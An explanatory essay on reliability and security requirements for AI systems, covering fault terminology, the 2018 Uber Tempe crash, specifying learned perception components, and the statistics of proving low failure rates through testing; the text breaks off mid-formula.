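# Reliability and Security Requirements for AI Systems

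## What reliability and security requirements ask of an AI system

Governments, standards bodies and customers set requirements for how reliably an AI system does its job and how well it withstands attack. These requirements appear in voluntary principles, technical standards and, increasingly, law. Most are forms of two basic requirements. The first is that the system should perform consistently with its specification, which states what it must do and under which conditions, precisely enough to tell success from failure. The second is that its security should match the harm that could result if somebody stole the system, tampered with it or used it for another purpose.

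Reliability and security requirements are older than modern AI, and so is their vocabulary. Much of it comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with computers that people can justifiably trust. A joint committee began to settle the field's terms in 1980, and its work led to a reference paper, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper's definitions cover anything from a single logic gate to a network of computers and its human operators, so they fit AI systems fairly easily.

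### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure", near synonyms in everyday speech, for three points along a causal chain. A failure occurs when the service that users receive stops being correct. An error is a part of the system's state, usually hidden, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

Suppose a programmer writes the wrong limit into a program that calculates drug doses. This fault lies dormant until an unusual patient record makes the program run that line and store a wrong number, which is the error. If another step overwrites the number before it is used, the program does not fail, and Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors end this way. If the number reaches the screen as a dose, the program has failed. The failed program is then a fault in the larger system of nurses, charts and pumps that relies on it, and the same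 chain can start again there.

For AI, it matters a great deal whether failure is judged against a system's intended function or its written specification. Avižienis and colleagues judge it against the function, and treat the specification as a description of that function which may be wrong. A system can therefore follow its specification exactly and still deliver something unacceptable. They call the cause a specification fault, and concede that people may recognise it only afterwards, from the damage, and that failures defined this way can be "subjective and disputable". Testers and certifiers need a firmer standard, so they reserve "failure" for departures from the written specification and treat a bad specification as a separate problem, which means that a system can injure somebody without failing in their sense of the word.

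### Reliability, robustness, safety and security

The 2004 taxonomy defines reliability as "continuity of correct service". Engineers measure it as the probability that a system performs to specification for a given time or number of uses under stated conditions. For example, a component that fails on average once in 10,000 uses, with each use independent, has a 99% chance of getting through 100 uses without a failure but only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000.

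Consistency is narrower and means that repeating the same task under the same conditions gives the same result. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is consistent but inaccurate.

Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. In AI, the word usually means maintaining performance when inputs or surroundings change. *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, a training tool developed with the UK Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, usefully distinguishes reliability, which is performance within the defined operating conditions, from robustness, which is how the system behaves outside them.

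Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. It can conflict with the other properties. For example, a train that stops at every doubtful signal is safe but rarely available.

Security combines confidentiality (nobody learns what they are not authorised to learn), integrity (nobody alters the system without authority) and availability (authorised users can use the system). It differs from reliability because attackers, unlike rain or worn bearings, look for the weakest point in a design. In the taxonomy, an attack is a malicious external fault. It usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do harm.

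In practice, a system can be reliable without being secure. A server program with an unchecked buffer, meaning it writes data into a region of memory without checking that the data fits, may process every ordinary message correctly for years. It is highly reliable by any count of failures in normal use, but it is insecure because an attacker can send an oversized message that no honest user would send.

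In a fatal crash in Arizona, an AI system followed its design, but the design was unsafe. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software's classification of her switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time it switched, the software discarded her tracking history, so for most of that time it predicted that she would stay put or travel along the next lane.

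The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The system did not alert the human operator during the delay. When the delay ended, the braking the design permitted could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car was still traveling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian. The design relied on the operator to act in emergencies, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

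Mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle is a failure under any sensible specification, but the one-second pause and the lack of last-ditch braking were deliberate, so a flawless implementation of the same design would still have paused. The design also made little provision for pedestrians. Fortune (2019) quoted an earlier NTSB document as saying that it "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report gives a more qualified account. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it might predict a crossing from the speed of someone it continually detected and classified as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman in Tempe as one. Uber later changed the software to retain tracking histories and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only lessen the impact.

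### Random and systematic faults

Hardware wears out. Metal fatigues, insulation degrades, and now and then radiation flips a bit in memory. Nobody can predict when a particular part will go, but across thousands of similar parts the breakdowns come at fairly steady rates, and safety engineers call the underlying faults random. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, the design or the code. Every copy of the product carries it from the first day, and it produces the same error whenever the same conditions recur. (Avižienis and colleagues draw nearly the same line under other names, between natural physical faults and development faults.)

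Hardware breakdowns and software design faults need different remedies. Suppose, for illustration, that a hardware channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight. With a second, identical channel, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million if they break down independently. Now suppose the 1 in 1,000 is the chance that the flight produces an input the software handles wrongly. A second copy of that software would get the same input and make the same mistake, so the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. Protecting against design faults requires separate designs and implementations of the same function, which engineers call design diversity.

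Software has only systematic faults, because it has no material to wear out, but some of its failures look random. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults remaining in large programs are "elusive", meaning that they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are hard to reproduce. Programs can also seem to age as unreleased memory builds up over weeks of running, but the cause is a coding mistake that was there from the start. The randomness in a software failure rate comes from the inputs, so the rate changes when the inputs change, even if the code stays the same.

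All this also applies to a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of programming it. Every copy has the same learned numbers and so the same weaknesses. The computer running it can still break down, but that is a hardware fault. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so they may answer the same question differently each time. But the model and its settings determine the odds of each answer, so if one copy has a 2% chance of giving a dangerous answer, every copy does.

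### How developers make a learned component

In conventional software, developers write out all the logic. *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), from the Australian government's National Artificial Intelligence Centre, contrasts this with AI development, in which developers define an objective and constraints, choose a dataset and apply a learning algorithm. In the simplest case, the dataset is a large set of examples, each pairing an input *x* (such as a photograph) with the desired output *y* (such as "pedestrian"). The model is a mathematical function *f* with adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. During training, the algorithm repeatedly runs the examples through the function, measures how far each output *f*(*x*) is from *y*, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average discrepancy. The developers then fix the weights. Running the trained function on new inputs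 is called inference, and in most products it doesn't change the weights. If the developers later train the model further on new data, the result is in effect a new component, and evidence about the old one may not apply to it.

Training therefore secures only a low average error on the examples. A model often performs well on other inputs that resemble them, but this isn't guaranteed. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The difference may exist from the outset. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre gives the example of diagnostic tools trained mostly on data from men and from a narrow range of ethnic groups, which may miss or misdiagnose disease in women and non-white patients. The difference may also arise later, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a city repaints its road signs.

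A shift in the mix of inputs can substantially change a system's error rate. Suppose an image classifier errs on 1% of daytime pictures and 20% of night-time ones. Its overall error rate would be just under 2% on a test set with 5% night pictures, but 10.5% for a delivery fleet that does half its driving after dark. The classifier is the same in both cases, and the test result was accurate for the mix of pictures in the test.

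A programmer can usually trace a mistake in ordinary code to a particular line and correct it. When a learned component makes a mistake, the cause may be a gap in the data, a badly chosen objective or a pattern spread across millions of weights, and often nobody can tell which. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre says AI systems are often less transparent than comparable conventional software and more complex to test and verify.

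### The two demands in official principles

The most widely cited statement of both requirements comes from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Principle 1.4 of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, so that they "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. Ministers revised the Recommendation in May 2024, adding that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment.

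Australia's version is closer to the language engineers use. Under the fifth principle of the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), systems should "reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose" and be accurate and reproducible as appropriate. Developers should adopt safety measures "proportionate to the magnitude of potential risks". Security falls under the fourth principle, which covers finding vulnerabilities, resilience to attack and the potential for abuse, but calls only for "appropriate" measures. The principles were always voluntary. The government now presents its October 2025 guidance as their successor, though the APS Academy still offers them to all federal public servants under the title *AI Ethics Principles*. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, uses similar terms, requiring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk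 systems.

It is hard to hold a developer to these principles without a specification, and "intended purpose" does not provide one. A purpose such as spotting pedestrians does not specify a tolerable error rate or the weather conditions in which the system must work. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre gives organisations sound advice to define acceptance criteria that reflect intended use, context and risk, but it leaves them to come up with the criteria. Its glossary also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the user's needs. Uber's one-second pause could have passed verification but would have failed validation.

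Developers must also show that a system meets its requirements. *Reliability for AI in UK Defence* quotes the Ministry of Defence's principle that systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", within acceptable performance parameters that are regularly reviewed. The principle does not specify how many tests, or what kind, would demonstrate this. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre considers it impossible to evaluate every possible use of a general-purpose model.

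How much protection is enough may be the hardest question to settle, because "proportionate", "appropriate" and "unreasonable" do not specify a level. In its commentary in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD accepts that some risks call for a higher standard of prevention than others, and leaves governments to work out how far existing law on unreasonable risk applies to AI. Safety standards have long used integrity levels to grade functions by the harm their failure could cause. Avižienis and colleagues also count an unjustifiably strict requirement as a fault, citing the American project to replace ageing air traffic control systems. Its original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, while the new contract of 1994 allowed five minutes. By then, the failed development had wasted $1.5 billion.

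## Writing a specification for a component that learns from data

Developers mostly turn to machine learning for tasks that nobody can write out as rules. Recognising a pedestrian is the usual example. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out somebody in a wheelchair. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests writing "person" instead, but concedes that any definition outside mathematics is ambiguous in this way. (Developers of language models have the same trouble, since they write their behaviour specifications in ordinary prose.)

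Rules about what a pedestrian looks like leave some pedestrians out. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, suggest that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But plenty of pedestrians don't fit this rule, such as a person with one arm or one whose head is behind a parked van. Salay and Czarnecki therefore advise developers to check first whether they need the category at all. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" requires learning, while "detect obstacles within 10 metres" is precise enough to program, using radar and laser sensors. The obstacle requirement is also stricter, because every pedestrian is an obstacle, so it is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, though not for one that must predict where the obstacle will go next.

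When a component must learn from data, the training data serve as part of its specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) calls them "a large indirect part of the design specification", and sometimes they are the only statement of what the developers want.

Labelled examples are a poor substitute for a written specification. A rule covers every input it describes, whereas a million labelled photographs specify the right answer only for those million. Many different models can fit the same examples equally well, as *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) points out, and the training algorithm produces just one of them. Two detectors with identical scores could disagree about a man carrying a ladder, and the data would not show which was right. Dangerous situations also tend to be rare, so the data usually contain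 few of them.

The loss matters because safety engineers check a product against its specification. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. They calculated that about half the methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, become unusable without a specification. This estimate assumes engineers can understand the implementation, which they usually can't with a neural network.

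### Thresholds and design domains

The simplest partial specification is a performance threshold over an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the developer intends the system to work. An invented example is "detect 95% of pedestrians within 40 metres, in daylight, on dry urban roads". *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* sets out such a specification as two tables, one for how often each kind of object appears and one for how often the component may mistake one kind for another. Both are necessary because an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of inputs.

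The domain is a set of assumptions, and the guarantee depends on them. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use a standard formula from requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

A system built to specification S satisfies requirement R when the domain assumptions D hold. Suppose R is "pedestrians can cross safely" and D includes "the crossing is visible". Fog can make that assumption false, so the system can violate R while still conforming to S. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) concludes that nobody can assume a system is safe outside its domain.

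A single threshold applies only to average performance across the domain. A detector could miss every child and still find 95% of pedestrians if children made up less than 5% of the test set. Developers can set separate thresholds for children, dusk and dark clothing, but they have to think of each case first.

### Properties that must always hold

A requirement on average performance can't rule out specific failures, so engineers write properties that must hold for every input of some kind. Salay and Czarnecki suggest necessary conditions (a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall), sufficient conditions like the two-legs rule, and invariants, which say that certain changes to the input should not change the output. If *F* is the detector, *I* an image and *g* an operation such as adding snow or shifting the picture one pixel to the right, the invariant is *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*). A related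 property, which can sometimes be proved mathematically, requires the same output for every image in a small region around a given one.

Such properties cover more inputs than any dataset could hold, but a component can satisfy an invariant and still give wrong answers. For example, a detector that never reports a pedestrian is invariant to snow. Salay and Czarnecki call another difficulty the grounding problem. The two-legs rule defines "pedestrian" in terms of legs, arms and heads, but nobody has a complete definition of those in pixels either. One partial solution is a jointed wire-frame model of the body that software can match against an image, though developers still have to train part of that model from examples.

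### Requirements relative to human perception

The snow invariant also needs a limit, because enough snow will hide a person completely. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set the limit by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, on the principle that a change that doesn't affect a person's judgement shouldn't affect the machine's.

The researchers first built a common scale for frost, blur, brightness and other image changes, using an existing measure of how much visual information an altered image retains. A score of 0 means no visible loss of quality, and scores near 1 mean that the image is almost unrecognisable. They then recruited about 2,000 people online, showed them images for a fifth of a second each, and asked whether each one contained a car. For each of eight kinds of change, they estimated the score at which people's performance fell by a statistically significant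 amount. With frost, people's accuracy did not fall significantly until the score passed 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those they gave for nearly unaltered images up to a score of 0.91.

These limits complete two requirements. Under correctness-preservation, the model must be at least as accurate on altered images within the human limit as it is on the originals. Under prediction-preservation, its answers must stay the same across the full tolerated range of changes as often as they do under barely visible ones. The second requirement needs no correct labels, so developers can check it on unlabelled pictures. Models can also rank differently on the two requirements. One model came second of seven for preserving accuracy on compressed images but last for preserving its answers.

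None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but on ordinary photographs the drops in accuracy were only about half a percentage point or less. ResNet50, a widely used model, went from 99.5% to 99.1% when the researchers added noise. Given the uncertainty in that test, passing would have required a score about one point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which was impossible because the clean score was already 99.5%. The results on small, low-resolution images are more worrying. One model fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes of contrast.

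Both requirements compare a model with itself, so a bad model can pass. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 satisfies correctness-preservation with only a third of its answers right, because it did no better on the original images. The limits apply only to the task and type of image tested. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on the low-resolution set. Human vision may also be too low a standard for some uses, since drivers too fail to see people at night.

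### Requirements on the data

If the data act as a specification, developers can at least specify the data. Salay and Czarnecki want the dataset to cover the whole range of inputs and to contain extra examples where mistakes would do the most harm, so that the error rate is lowest there. Practitioners seem to have little guidance on specifying data. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reports interviews in which four people said they lacked guidelines for selecting data, and six said they lacked requirements for variety and criteria for when a dataset was complete.

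Labels also need to be specified. Unless the instructions define whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, annotators will label such people inconsistently and the model will learn the inconsistency. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) notes that loose specifications of data and annotations make safety-critical software harder to verify, and that accurate annotation doesn't necessarily lead to correct predictions. This is the main limit of any data requirement, because constraining the training data doesn't guarantee a good model.

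### From a system target to a component target

Developers measure detection rates rather than the crashes society cares about. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this gap with two sample claims that an earlier safety-case template leaves unconnected: that a self-driving car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them.

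*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an aircraft example. A camera captures the ground ahead as the plane taxis, and a neural network checks the images for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. If it finds one, the system alerts the crew. The pilots also look for the signs, so safety assessors class a failed alert as minor and allow a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour.

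The assessors use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into failures of the whole system, to divide that allowance among the parts. Pai adjusts for flight length and the number of signs on the way, then gives the sign-detecting component a limit of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

It is unusual to give software such a limit at all. Aviation guidelines avoid failure probabilities for software. But a fixed network's failure rate, like any program's, comes from its inputs, so Pai defines its failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong:

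P(failure) = Σ P(*x*), summed over every input *x* for which *f*(*x*) is incorrect

The component doesn't rely on a single image. It examines 12 in the time available for a warning, and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails when the network misses seven or more. If each image has the same chance *p* of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of failure is:

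P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. This reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. Checking that the measured error rate is close enough to the true one would take 26,393 independent samples, using a formula that makes no assumption about how the data are distributed and is therefore pessimistic.

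A network can thus miss one image in ten while the component misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. Voting makes this possible, but only if the misses are independent. Pai acknowledges that they aren't, because the 12 images show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same angle. He defends assuming independence as a way to set requirements, which he says engineers must verify with realistic, correlated sequences. That defence works only if the engineers test the limit for whole signs as well as the limit for single images. If the misses always came together, a network that missed 10% of images would cause the component to miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work, and accepts that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

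### A worked example: missed frames in a braking system

A simpler case shows how much depends on independence. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose a car's braking function may miss a needed stop at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or once in 10 million hours. The car meets a crossing pedestrian 0.1 times an hour, or once every ten hours. The function may therefore miss:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ of encounters, or one in a million

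Suppose a system's probability of failure must be at most 10⁻⁶, and it fails only when its detector misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames. If frame errors are independent and each has probability *p*, the chance of ten misses is *p*¹⁰. The target then allows *p* ≈ 0.25, so the detector may miss a quarter of all frames. If the errors are fully dependent, a detector that misses the first frame misses all ten, so the allowed miss rate per frame is 10⁻⁶. These two component targets differ by a factor of about 250,000, although the system target is the same.

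A per-frame test can't distinguish between these situations. Two detectors could each miss 5% of frames but fail at very different rates. If one misses frames at random, its chance of ten misses in a row is about one in 10 trillion. If the other detects 19 out of 20 pedestrians in every frame but never detects the twentieth, it fails in 5% of encounters, which is 50,000 times the allowance. Even a detector that consistently misses only one pedestrian in 100,000 fails at ten times the allowed rate, even if it detects everyone else perfectly.

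Real detectors have blind spots of this kind. Bennaceur and colleagues connected YOLOv5, a general-purpose object detector, to the brakes of a car in a driving simulator. With weather and clothing held fixed, YOLOv5 detected adults fairly steadily but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, so more frames of the same child would have helped little.

It is therefore safer to set the requirement per encounter and for each group of pedestrians, and to use the per-frame rate as a diagnostic. Salay and colleagues go further and define "hazardous misperception patterns", which pair a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash there. For a car waiting to turn left, the pattern is missing or misplacing an oncoming vehicle in enough consecutive frames that the car pulls out. Engineers can then limit how often each pattern may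 occur and work back to the errors in single frames.

### Quality models

A component with an excellent detection rate can still be too slow or use too much memory. To avoid overlooking such requirements, teams use quality models, which are checklists of the properties a product may need. ISO/IEC 25010 is the general quality model for software, and ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, adapts it to AI systems. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) object in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* that the AI version mixes properties of the whole system with properties of the learned component. Co-existence, for instance, means sharing a computer with other products without harming them. A team that supplies only the model can't test co-existence, but it can test whether the model meets the limits on response time and memory use that co-existence requires.

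Lewis and colleagues took 163 attributes from the ISO standards and two earlier studies, merged the duplicates, and kept those that a developer can test on the component alone, which left 30 attributes in seven categories. It isn't obvious which attributes qualify, and the four people who sorted them agreed only moderately before discussing them. Some of the definitions are useful for writing specifications. For example, a developer who retrains a model every month needs both repeatability, which is another name for consistency, and reproducibility, which means that training again on similar data produces a model that behaves the same way.

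The list addresses a tendency to favor accuracy over other properties. When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners what they test or ought to test, accuracy and similar measures made up about a fifth of the answers, three times as many as any other property. All 22 agreed that considering a wider set of attributes would expose more problems before release, though this was a small, invited group. The model contains no target values, so a team still has to derive them from its own system's needs. It also leaves out data quality, for which Lewis and colleagues plan a separate model.

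### The objection that a complete specification is impossible

Nobody has fully specified what a pedestrian is, and Bennaceur and colleagues call a complete advance specification "unrealistic" for learned systems. This is a serious objection in safety engineering because ISO 26262 assumes that engineers have specified a component's safety requirements completely, so that they can trace each hazard to a requirement and each requirement to a test. An incomplete specification therefore leaves a gap in the argument that the product is safe.

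An incomplete specification can still rule out particular failures, sometimes with proof. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does this with "perception contracts". A contract maps each true state of a vehicle, such as its position in the lane, to a set of readings that the perception software might produce. The software's actual readings must fall within that set, at least in some part of the environment, and the vehicle must stay safe whichever of those readings its controller receives. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane-keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. Nobody has to define what a lane marking looks like for the proof to work, but the contract must hold, and the evidence for that comes from data.

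Naming a failure also makes it possible to fix it and check the result. After Bennaceur and colleagues identified the problem with children, they tried several repairs. A larger version of the detector was more accurate on average but slower, and it still braked too late at short distances, so a requirement for average accuracy would have favoured a change that didn't solve the problem. Retraining on 50 examples of the failures barely helped, but retraining on 1,000 images of children cut collisions from 100% to zero in the clear-weather scenarios that had previously failed. Another repair needed no retraining. They made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, and it then hit the child in 2 of 25 runs. They also wrote explicit visibility limits into the design domain. These were small experiments in a simulator, with as few as five runs per type of pedestrian in fog, so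 the drop to zero collisions is encouraging but far from a guarantee.

I think the reply succeeds, but only for failures that somebody has thought of.

Bennaceur and colleagues chose to vary pedestrian size, clothing, direction and weather in their search, and they don't claim to have found every way the system could fail. The rest of the system has to protect against the remaining failures, for example by braking for any obstacle the radar detects, however the classifier labels it.

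## How much testing a reliability claim needs

The most direct evidence for a reliability claim is a long run of tests without a failure. Suppose a component fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants to claim a failure probability below *p* decides how small the chance of a lucky pass must be, usually α = 5%, and solves for *n*:

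(1 − *p*)^*n* = α, so *n* = ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the tester needs about 3/*p* tests.

| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

The 95% means that a component with a failure probability of *p* or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that the claim is true. A test plan that allows one failure needs more tests, about 4.7/*p*.

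The example braking system in the previous section was allowed to miss at most one pedestrian encounter in a million, so its developers would need 3 million encounters without a miss. At one encounter every ten hours, that would take 30 million hours of driving, or nearly three and a half years for a thousand cars driving day and night.

### Why testing can't support the highest targets

Aviation has much stricter targets. Regulators want civil airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends the figure as reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But testing to this target would take 3/*p*, or 3 billion, failure-free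 hours, which is about 340,000 years for a single copy.

Testing more copies of a system in parallel doesn't shorten the test enough to verify very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and cost usually limits testing to ten copies or fewer.

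Testers can save time if the system acts only occasionally, because they can skip the idle time between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing for the same target if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip.

Testers could also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyse, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the frequent faults early, and the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the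 faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers could also use design diversity, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system takes a majority vote. Voting improves reliability, but engineers can't calculate by how much without measuring how often versions fail together, which again takes too long. The versions don't fail independently. If they did, and each of three versions was wrong once in a million runs, two would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. Two neural networks trained on similar images probably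 share hard inputs too.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Driving miles

For self-driving cars, the natural benchmark is the human driver. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive to show that it matches or beats American drivers. In 2013, those drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

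| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row is the failure-free rule. The last row comes from a formula for comparing two rates:

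*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human rate per mile and λ₁ is the fleet's assumed true rate. The constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, small improvements take far more miles to prove. Proving a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could prove its cars' safety by test-driving them before selling them. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

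Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American urban areas through June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million through March, so about 50 million of those miles were driven from April through June.

The total is close to 275 million miles, but the failure-free figure no longer applies. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The death counts even if Waymo's car did nothing wrong, because the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. If this is the only death on record, the one-failure rule requires about 435 million miles. Showing a 20% improvement would take more than 50 years at the current pace.

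Crashes with injuries are now common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for the company's human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the published percentages imply about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. These differences are too large to be luck, so the remaining doubts are whether the comparison is fair and how well it applies to other conditions.

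### What the count takes for granted

The 3/*p* rule is only as good as its assumptions, and learned components strain all of them.

The tests must follow the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even an ordinary operating system's reliability differs greatly from site to site, and that nobody knew how to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. With a learned component, it is often unclear which differences between environments matter. For example, engineers may match the weather and time of day, then find that the detector is sensitive to a type of raincoat.

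Tests must also be independent, and successive frames of the same pedestrian are not. If each encounter supplies ten nearly identical frames, 3 million frames cover only 300,000 encounters, which support a claim of one failure in 100,000 instead of one in a million. A fleet that passes the same junctions every day has a milder form of the same problem.

Testing requires deciding correctly whether each output was a failure. Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program. For image recognition, the judge is usually a person or a larger model, and both make mistakes. A judge that misses half the failures at random doubles the number of tests needed. If the judge misses the same half-hidden pedestrians as the detector being tested, no number of tests will reveal the problem. A judge that wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 tests will produce 3,000 false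 alarms in 3 million tests, and someone has to check each one.

Finally, the component must stay the same during the tests and afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing a fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the program could become. To be as confident as before, testers have to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining a network changes more than most fixes do, because it can alter millions of weights at once and change the network's outputs on inputs unrelated to the original problem. If developers add the failed tests to the training data, they also need new tests, since passing the old ones may only show that the network has learned those examples.

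A rough calculation shows how quickly an update can use up a reliability allowance. (The figures are illustrative.) Suppose the braking system has passed its 3 million encounters and the developers then retrain it. They think there is a 1% chance that retraining has created a weakness that causes one miss in 10,000 encounters. That possibility alone contributes:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

This contribution equals the whole allowance. But the old evidence can still reduce the testing needed. If the new version passes 30,000 fresh encounters, the chance that it has such a weakness falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the contribution falls to a twentieth of the allowance. So 30,000 tests may be enough, whereas starting again would take 3 million, but only if the developers can justify the 1% figure, which few could do.

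Unannounced updates are worse than announced ones because customers don't know they need to retest. A supplier that rents out a model over the internet may replace it with another under the same name. The customer's test records then describe a model it no longer uses. Contract terms that require notice of changes or a fixed version are therefore as much a reliability measure as testing is.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

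Developers usually have some evidence about a system's reliability before they test it, such as tests of an earlier version or experience with similar products. Bayesian statistics lets them count that evidence. They express their belief about the failure rate before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then update it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini use a prior with two parameters. Roughly, *a* acts as a number of failures already seen and *b* as a number of hours already observed. After *x* failures in *t*₀ hours of testing, the expected failure rate is:

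(*a* + *x*) ÷ (*b* + *t*₀)

If the test had no failures, the chance of running for another *t* hours without one is:

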